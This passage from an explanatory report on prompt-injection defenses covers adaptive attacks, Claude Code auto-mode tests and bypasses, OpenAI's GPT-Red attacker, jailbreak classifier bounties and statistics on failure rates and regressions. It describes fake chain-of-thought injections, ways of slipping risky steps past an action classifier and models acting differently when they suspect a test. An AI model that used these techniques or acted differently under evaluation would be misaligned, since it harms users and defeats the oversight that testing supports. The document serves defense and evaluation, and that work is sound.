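The researchers also had results from the automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants collectively succeeded in all 29. This comparison favors the participants, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

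Success rates per submission were much lower. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defense and 0.4% worked with MELON. MELON may have made each attempt much less likely to work, although at least one attack still succeeded. But these rates also depend on who took part and how often they resubmitted a working attack to shorten it. With PromptGuard in front of another Gemini model, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, even though the detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

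Nasr and colleagues argue that an experiment of this kind can never prove a defense robust and can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". One working attack refutes the claim that a defense stops all attacks, but a better attacker might still succeed where many others have failed. They therefore recommend that developers try hard to break their own defenses and make it easy for others to try, for example by releasing the code.

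### How far the results apply to real attackers

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computation it would take. A defense that made attacks take ten times as much computation could be worth having and still fail their test. Most of these defenses, though, took little computation to break. When the search succeeded, the median number of tries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense. PIGuard raised the median for Gemini from 13 to 46, which would be a minor obstacle for an attacker who uses a program to write the attempts.

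The gap between the static and search columns also exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because the search had up to 800 tries and the static attack used one template. Some of those 800 texts might have worked without any feedback from the others. Comparing the search with 800 varied texts written in advance would separate the effect of adaptation from that of extra tries. But real attackers can also try more than once, so the higher figure is still the relevant one for an operator.

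The search against the detectors had access to their confidence scores. A vendor can make attacks harder by keeping these scores secret, but Proofpoint's spam scores leaked, and attackers can download some detectors and practice on their own copies. Someone who emails a victim can't normally watch the victim's agent at work, as the contestants could, but they may be able to open an account with the same product and watch the agent there.

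In 2025, Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defenses one at a time, whereas companies often use several. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that detectors based on unrelated signals should be harder to evade together, because one text has to get past all of them. Nasr and colleagues did test some pairs by combining the external defenses with MetaSecAlign. The search succeeded on 64% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign with PIGuard, 84% with MELON and at least 94% with Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, Protect AI or PromptGuard. PIGuard and MELON therefore added some protection, but no pair came close to stopping the search.

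Most of the twelve defenses came from research papers, although Model Armor is a commercial Google product. The experiments did not include other measures a company can take, such as limiting how often a user tries, closing suspicious accounts and investigating repeated failures. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the system decides what actions to take before it reads any outside content, because their attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such designs suit only some tasks. Their results therefore apply to defenses that depend on a model or detector to recognize or resist an attack.

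### Adaptive tests since then

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues also bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with success rates above 50%.

Adaptive attacks have also become easier to produce, because AI systems can now do much of the work. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated". In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers had coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of three defenses, including Data Sentinel and MELON, and write attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 36.57% of banking tasks against GPT-5-nano, compared with 13.9% for an evolutionary search like the one in the 2025 study. The 2025 success rates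 are therefore better read as minimums.

Some developers have responded with stronger tests of their own. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a separate attacker against each version of each model, with and without the defense. *MINE* (2026) tested its defense against an attack that was designed with full knowledge of the defense and placed two injections at opposite ends of a document. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. These results are promising but come from a single attack plan by the defense's own developers. Many of the thirteen image defenses had done well in similar tests before outsiders attacked them.

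*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attackers could make a model reveal secrets. An AI attacker revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. But nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked the model's answers before the user received them. Like other deterministic controls, such a check covers only harms that someone can define in advance.

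The newest models resist adaptive attacks better than some others, but not reliably. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested several models against an attacker that was built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon and couldn't read the target's private reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most robust target, resisting 87% of the attacks when the attacker had 150 tries and 66% at the full budget. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 3% and 1% under the same two conditions.

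## What a low measured failure rate shows

Most of the attack success rates in the last section were high, but vendors now report some close to zero. A low rate supports a rate fix only if the vendor also states who the attackers were, what access they had, how many tries they got, what counted as a success, which version they attacked, and when. Depending on these details, one product can have several very different failure rates, all correct, as Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, did in August 2026.

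### The test of auto mode

Claude Code runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission first. Users approve 97% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that many click without reading. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14.

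Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test how well this setup resists prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. An attack counted as a success if it would have made the agent do something irreversible that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Opus 5, and the results for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 were the same. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex with a similar automatic reviewer, 42 of 720 attempts succeeded (5.83%).

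Anthropic published more detail than many vendors do, including the exact version of each product. Its engineers also couldn't tune the system to pass, because the attacks were kept from them. But the attacks had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so this was a static test.

The result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to zero could easily be luck. The reviewer's contribution is much clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in 19.03% of attempts without it.

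Two other tests in Anthropic's post measured the classifier more directly. In one, 1,053 paid testers each received a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In the other, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because these attacks were built to find the classifier's weak points.

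### Attacks designed for auto mode

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (August 26, 2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes a way to make the agent run an attacker's code. The user only asks for a summary of a web page. The attacker's site then puts a series of ordinary-looking obstacles in the agent's way, and each reasonable response brings the agent closer to running the code. At one point, the agent refuses to run a program from the site and writes its own replacement. Rehberger planned for this refusal, because the replacement sets off the attack.

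Rehberger tested three variants five times each. They worked three, three and four times, or in ten of 15 runs, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Rehberger pointed out that the sample was small, and The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes him calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate goes from about 38% to 88%, which is wide but far from zero. This rate is for a finished attack and leaves out any failed attempts that went into designing it, so it doesn't measure the chance that a skilled attacker who starts today will find one.

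A second researcher, veganmosfet, got a similar result with a different attack in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*. A puzzle led the agent to download an untrusted program and run it in a homemade test environment that offered no real protection. This worked in six of ten runs. The classifier blocks any action it rates above 50 for severity, and in one blocked run it rated the decisive action 78. In a run where the attack succeeded, the agent had put the same step inside a longer script it wrote, and the classifier rated the command that started the script 15. Even so, veganmosfet calls Opus 5 with auto mode the hardest target for prompt injection so far.

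AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports another attack that ran code through auto mode. The attack worked with older Claude models and Sonnet 5 when a user asked the agent to check a software library for security flaws. It also worked on Codex with GPT-5.5.

The next table compares the results for auto mode. The second and third rows measure only the classifier, and the others measure the model and classifier together.

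| Test | Attack | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | 72 injection scenarios optimized against an older model | 0 of 720 |
| Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks inserted into coding records | 7%, after improvements |
| Study with paid testers | A clearly dangerous command | 116 of 1,053 (11%) |
| Rehberger | Three variants of a chain designed for Opus 5 in auto mode | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| veganmosfet | One puzzle designed for Opus 5 in auto mode | 6 of 10 (60%) |

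### Whether the results conflict

Anthropic reported that no attack in the commissioned test succeeded against its models in auto mode. Rehberger's result is consistent with that report, but it contradicts Cat Wu of Anthropic, who had said of auto mode at a conference that summer that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (quoted in Willison 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). When Anthropic published its figures, Willison wrote that he would love to believe them but wanted more independent confirmation. He suspected that auto mode couldn't stop an attack hidden in a software package whose installation looked like a normal part of the job.

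Rehberger and Trajectory Labs also counted different things as a success. Trajectory Labs counted harmful actions such as fraud, while Rehberger's code contacted a server and opened the calculator, which is a standard harmless demonstration. The difference matters little in practice, because an attacker who can run any code on someone's computer can also steal the files on it.

A better defense of Anthropic's figure is that Rehberger's attack may not be a prompt injection. In a later post, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that the model never follows malicious instructions from the website, but makes its own decisions in an environment the attacker has arranged. On that view, a 0% rate for prompt injection could be accurate and still leave out an attack that achieves the same result. Because the harm to the user is the same either way, a failure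 rate is more useful if it defines a successful attack by the harm rather than the technique.

Rehberger reported the chain to Anthropic, which told him auto mode was working as designed. He paraphrases the rest of its reply as saying that auto mode is a convenience that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and doesn't guarantee security. Crosley adds that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative". This means Anthropic doesn't treat auto mode as a security boundary, so it hasn't committed to fixing every way past it. Crosley and Rehberger both place the real boundary in the operating system, which can isolate the agent and limit its network connections.

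The reply is consistent with Anthropic's original post, which said near the end that auto mode relies on classification and "does not eliminate risk". It is less consistent with the prominence of the 0% figure. A reader could easily assume that figure covers a determined attacker, but Anthropic had no test of auto mode that supported that assumption.

### What zero in 720 can rule out

Suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

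upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.42%. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. A true rate of 0.05% would still produce no successes about 70% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.05% would take about 6,000 independent attempts without a success.

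But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, and repeats of one scenario are likely to turn out alike. If an attack either always works or never does, the nine extra runs add nothing. The sample is then 72, and the upper bound is about 4.1%. For cases in between, statisticians use an effective sample size:

effective *n* = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result). With ρ at 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.3%. If no attack succeeds, every run has the same result, so the test can't be used to estimate ρ. The attacks by Rehberger and veganmosfet worked in some runs and not in others, so ρ is probably below 1, at least for attacks like theirs. A cautious reader should still use 4.1%.

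The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol has the same problem. Each scenario had ten runs, so the 42 successful attacks on it must have come from at least five scenarios. Five vulnerable scenarios out of 72, compared with none, would be only weak evidence of a difference, while 30 would be very strong evidence. A vendor can settle this by publishing the number of successful attacks in each scenario.

Ten runs also give little information about any one scenario. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and after ten failures the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on an attack's success rate is still 26%.

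None of these bounds applies to Rehberger's chain. They hold only if the next attack comes from the same source as the 72 in the test, and Rehberger built his for this target after the test was over. Running the same 72 scenarios a million times would have brought the first bound close to zero without making his attack any less likely to work.

### One try and a thousand tries

A low rate per try can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

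1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try independently has a 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after 100 tries, 39% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 10,000. The tries can be spread across many victims. If 1,000 people's agents read the same malicious web page, the attacker has had 1,000 tries.

Real tries are rarely independent, and an average of 0.05% can come from very different situations.

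| Where the 0.05% comes from | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|
| Every try has the same independent 0.05% chance. | 39% |
| In 1% of scenarios, 5% of tries work. In the rest, none do. | 1% in a scenario chosen at random, and nearly 100% in a vulnerable one |
| One attack text in 2,000 always works. The others never do. | 0.05% with one text repeated, and 39% with 1,000 texts chosen at random |

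Correlation therefore helps the defender if the attacker is stuck with one text or one scenario, because more tries then add little, but an attacker who is free to choose benefits from it. In the second situation, an attacker who finds a vulnerable scenario can keep trying it and will almost certainly succeed within 100 tries. In the third, a text that works once will work every time, and its owner can sell it. Attackers who learn from their failures do better still, because their later tries are more likely to succeed than their first, as in the adaptive searches that Nasr and colleagues ran.

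Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show correlation between tries in practice. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, one type of attack on an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. If the tries had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, and 200 would have made success practically certain, so some targets must have been much harder than others. Safeguards lowered the rate within 200 tries to 57.1%, but an attacker who kept trying still succeeded more often than not.

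All 200 attempts against the same model failed in a restricted programming environment. A single rate for "Claude Opus 4.6" would not have shown the difference between the two settings.

### What developers report now

Developers publish most of these figures in system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany new models. One Anthropic card has separate sections for attacks by outside testers, a live bug bounty, and adaptive attackers in programming, computer use and browser use. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 card for Opus 5 that the largest gains over Opus 4.8 in its agent tests were in resistance to prompt injection.

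According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a general injection test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. For programming, Digital Applied (2026) cites the card for Fable 5, which reports a success rate for adaptive attacks of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, at 200 attempts per scenario.

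OpenAI's figures for its GPT-6 models look similar at first. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives scores from an outside analysis of OpenAI's system card. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of instructions planted in outside content and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%, so the attacks succeeded 2.87% and 4.20% of the time. Sol also scored 99.99% on a test with conflicting commands in its instructions.

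| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection test | 2.0% | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's injection test | 2.6% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's injection test | 2.8% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on programming | 0.41% | 200 per scenario |
| GPT-6 Sol | Planted instructions | 2.87% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Luna | Planted instructions | 4.20% | Not given |

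This table doesn't give a reliable ranking of the models. GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% is almost the same as Fable 5's 2.8%, but Fable 5's figure is for 15 tries. If Sol's is for one try and the tries were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 35% of the time. If the tries were correlated, that figure would be lower, but the single-try rate alone isn't enough to calculate how much lower. The tests also used different attacks, which may not have been equally strong.

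The 0.41% for Fable 5 also needs careful interpretation. It is probably the share of all attempts that succeeded. If it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the test would need at least 240 or so scenarios, because one success among fewer would give a higher figure. A 0.41% success rate per attempt would mean a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 if the attempts were independent. But if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, most scenarios would have none.

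Small differences between models may not mean much either. Anthropic noted in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, yet their scores differ by 0.2 percentage points, and the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 is only three times that. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more convincing.

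Outside evaluators don't use a single standard either. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers misuse by a model's own user, reports the chance of a break within one attempt rather than within 15. In November 2026, it listed rates of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons. At 1.4%, a user would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 independent attempts. Gray Swan applies the same test to 54 models and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, so its figures are better for comparing models than those from different developers' cards.

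### Whether the rate carries over to real use

A model may behave differently in a test than in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. The audit covered general behavior, not prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate the size or direction of the effect. If a model is more suspicious of planted instructions when it suspects a test, the measured attack success rate will be too low.

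The product also changes after the test. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code, which had reached 2.1.228 by the time of veganmosfet's experiments. Fable 5, one of the three models with a clean result, has since had successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the most recent, Fable 5.2, on November 9. OpenAI had updated Codex's automatic reviewer before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic acknowledged that the update could change the result. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps, where agents encounter different content and have different tools. It noted that the published data covered only Claude Code.

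## Repair by retraining, and how regressions are tracked

An update to an AI product can repair a weakness, bring back an old one, or do both. Developers usually repair a learned defense by retraining it on examples that include the new attacks. OpenAI has described this process, first for a single browser agent and later for its main models.

### OpenAI's repair loop for Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type in the user's accounts. In December 2025, OpenAI released a security update for the agent because its own automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, had found a new class of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the exploits. The attacker puts an email in the user's inbox that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to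 the CEO. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and resigns on the user's behalf.

OpenAI retrained the agent's model, giving priority to attacks that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. Records of successful attacks can show where to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's prompt, or controls elsewhere in the system. If OpenAI notices criminals using a new technique, it can put that technique through the same process.

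OpenAI's attacker model has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning after each simulated attempt. This makes OpenAI more likely to find a given attack first, but outsiders may look for attacks that the attacker model never tries.

OpenAI describes this work as finding and patching exploits. If the resignation email no longer works, that is an instance fix. The post doesn't define the new class of attack or give its success rate before and after the update, so it doesn't support a claim of a family fix or a rate fix.

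### How GPT-Red learns to attack

In July 2026, OpenAI published figures for a much larger version of this loop. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain how it learned by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders train against each other. Each round has six steps:

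1. The training program picks a task, such as researching a question on the web, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
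4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the original task.
6. The program adjusts both models to make rewarded behavior more likely.

The defender has to finish its task because it could otherwise learn to resist attacks by doing nothing.

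Early in training, GPT-Red mostly wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it came up with the fake chain of thought, text that imitates the defender's private reasoning. In one example, a search result contained fake reasoning about a company policy, followed by a decision to run a command. The defender treated this text as its own reasoning and ran the command, which sent out the user's data.

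The spam-filter game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated fell into a cycle because each filter learned only from the latest spam. Wallace and colleagues reduced the risk of cycling by using many defenders. When GPT-Red's predecessors trained against a single defender, they often settled on one narrow type of attack. In a smaller self-play experiment, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender. The defenders' average resistance to a separate set of attacks also rose fairly steadily.

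OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna.

### What GPT-Red's results support

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) and the paper report several results that are easy to confuse.

| Result | What OpenAI measured | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 84% of scenarios broken, compared with 13% for people | GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1, an older model | No fix, only the strength of the attacker |
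| Success down from over 95% to under 10% | Fake chain-of-thought attacks on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | A rate fix for one family, if the limit is 10% |
| 0.05% success | GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol | A rate fix against GPT-Red |
| Under 4% success | GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 in the scenarios of a public contest | A rate fix against GPT-Red in unfamiliar scenarios |
| 50% to 89% of attacks resisted | Strong attacks and types of task left out of GPT-5.6's training | No fix, but some carryover to unfamiliar attacks |

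The 84% comes from OpenAI's copy of a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. GPT-Red could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting them. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker and one attempt, did about as well as the people. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

The result for fake chains of thought comes closest to fixing a whole family of attacks. On the paper's test set, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. About one attack in 25 still worked, though. All the attacks also came from a single OpenAI attacker that specialized in the technique, so someone else's fake reasoning might look different. It is encouraging that researchers outside OpenAI independently discovered the same kind of attack at about the same time, because an internal attacker is useful if it finds attacks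 that outsiders would soon find too.

The 0.05% figure is the easiest to misread. It covers "direct" injections, in which the attacker writes in the chat itself and tries to override the developer's instructions, for example to make the model reveal a secret PIN. These attacks are more like jailbreaks than like attacks planted in emails and web pages. GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks by the same attacker, so the figure mainly shows that the training achieved its immediate aim.

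Wallace and colleagues also ran stricter tests. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of its robustness training. The share of attacks that still worked in these tests ranged from one in nine to nearly half. An average attacker would succeed less often because these attacks were unusually strong, but skilled attackers also select their strongest attacks. Grading errors can keep any model from a perfect score.

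### Whether resistance to GPT-Red carries over to other attackers

GPT-5.6 looks much worse on an outside benchmark. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. With a single attempt, they succeeded 3.1% of the time against Sol. The smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

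Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and this is only one benchmark. GPT-5.5 had also trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of those earlier rounds. But if the latest round had made the model much harder to manipulate in general, the difference on the benchmark should have been larger than 0.8 percentage points. The attacks that Trajectory Labs had optimized against a Claude model also suggest that the general improvement was limited, since 19% of them worked on Sol in Codex without the automatic reviewer.

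OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on attacks people wrote for the public contest. The model resisted all of them except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. But the test was static and used attacks written for older models, so it doesn't show how well the same people would do against GPT-5.6.

Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red was also trained less on attacks in images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed another class of attack. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red had found injections that made agents copy the injected text into their own emails and files, so that it could spread like a computer worm. OpenAI saw this only in simulations and plans to train future models against it.

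Retraining isn't always the best repair for the weaknesses such an attacker finds. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it sent the live agent a message whose fabricated details made it appear to come from a trusted administrator, and the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Training the agent on such messages would make the trick less likely to work, but software that verified the sender before allowing a price change would stop it whatever the message said.

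### Anthropic's classifiers from one version to the next

Anthropic has published results for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block jailbreaks that seek help with weapons. Claude writes most of the classifiers' training examples, following a list of rules about what is and isn't allowed.

In February 2025, Anthropic reported on a bug bounty for a prototype set of classifiers meant to block jailbreaks. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype cost too much to run and refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then tested a more practical version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals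 of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

Anthropic measured the 4.4% rate on a fixed set of prompts it had generated itself. It then invited the public to attack a demonstration system for a week. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The serious participants had spent about 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the system. The demonstration also graded answers automatically, so attackers learned at once whether they had succeeded.

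Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later said that a "bug bounty program" found one universal jailbreak. According to the original announcement, the bounty found none and the public demonstration found one. The two tests used different systems and questions, so the discrepancy matters when comparing versions.

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated classifier that protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that program ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. A result for one combination of classifier and model doesn't automatically apply to the next.

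Cunningham and colleagues compared four later setups. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if, on more than five of eight questions, it got an answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Setup | Relative cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
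| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues made the exchange classifier by letting their usual input classifier read the answers as well, not by retraining on new attacks. Testers then found fewer than half as many high-risk jailbreaks per attempt. Some of the improvement may have come from size, because a larger model was now checking the answers.

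The last two versions reduced the compute required. In the final system, a detector that uses very little compute reads the protected model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier. The system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

The evidence that the final system has a lower cost is much stronger than the evidence that it resists attacks better than the previous one. If the two systems had the same rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt, 198,000 attempts would still produce one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the rate of the first system in the table, this would happen about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

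Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing, less than half the time people spent on the public demonstration before and after it broke. Likewise, no single jailbreak got detailed answers to every question in the two-stage system's bounty. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

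The claimed fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. In its post, Anthropic reports an 87% fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the paper's comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall was only about a third. In both comparisons, the stronger defense did not increase refusals, which is an important part of a successful repair.

### How old attacks return while the average improves

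Training a learned defense on new attacks changes the numerical weights it also uses for old attacks, so it can change how the defense handles those old attacks. Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). They use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

Suppose a developer keeps an archive of 1,000 attacks and runs all of them on two versions of a model.

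| | New version resists | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version resisted | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version failed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The attack success rate has fallen from 10% to 5%, so the developer can truthfully announce that the new version fails half as often. But 30 attacks that the old version resisted now work, and they make up 60% of the remaining failures. If the developer had announced one of those 30 as fixed, that instance fix no longer holds. An attacker who saved old attempts and retries them after every update would discover that it works again.

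Developers can use McNemar's test to check whether such a change in the average is likely to be luck. The test uses only the 110 attacks that flipped, not the 890 that had the same result on both versions. If neither version were better, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 80 to 30 would occur only a few times in a million. However, the test doesn't show whether old attacks have returned. If 55 attacks had flipped each way, the result would show no difference between the versions, even though 55 old attacks were working again. Developers therefore need to list the negative flips as well as test the average.

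Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some flips are noise. If each of 1,000 attacks works 5% of the time on both versions, running each attack once per version will produce about 48 apparent negative flips. The developer can rerun those attacks many times to find the ones whose success rate has risen.

### Safeguards lost in later training

A model can also lose its defenses when someone trains it for another purpose. Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples so that it does a particular job better. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data also made the models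 they tested more willing to answer harmful requests, though the effect was smaller.

Those models are old, and newer ones may hold up better. But the harmless case matters most for tracking repairs, because nobody was trying to weaken the model's defenses. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could undo a repair without knowing it existed. The developer's test results apply only to the model it tested, so the company needs to rerun the attack tests on its own version. A separate classifier is less vulnerable to this problem, since fine-tuning the protected model doesn't change the classifier's weights. A detector that reads the model's internal activity, like the first stage of Anthropic's final system, may still need retraining, because fine-tuning can change that activity.

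### When a repair blocks legitimate files

A repair can also do harm by blocking too much. On April 21, 2010, McAfee released a routine antivirus update meant to detect a virus. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the software mistook svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, for that virus and removed or quarantined it. Many computers in companies, hospitals and schools restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but administrators often had to repair the machines one at a time. The company blamed a recent change to its quality-assurance process for letting the faulty update through.

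Testing the update on clean copies of common Windows versions would have revealed this mistake, but testing it on malware alone could not have, because the update may well have detected the virus it was written for. Vendors therefore keep collections of legitimate files and run every update on them before release. For language models, the equivalent is a collection of harmless requests, including ones that resemble attacks. OpenAI reports that it checked GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals and found that training against GPT-Red had not affected the model's normal abilities.

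### How developers check for lost repairs

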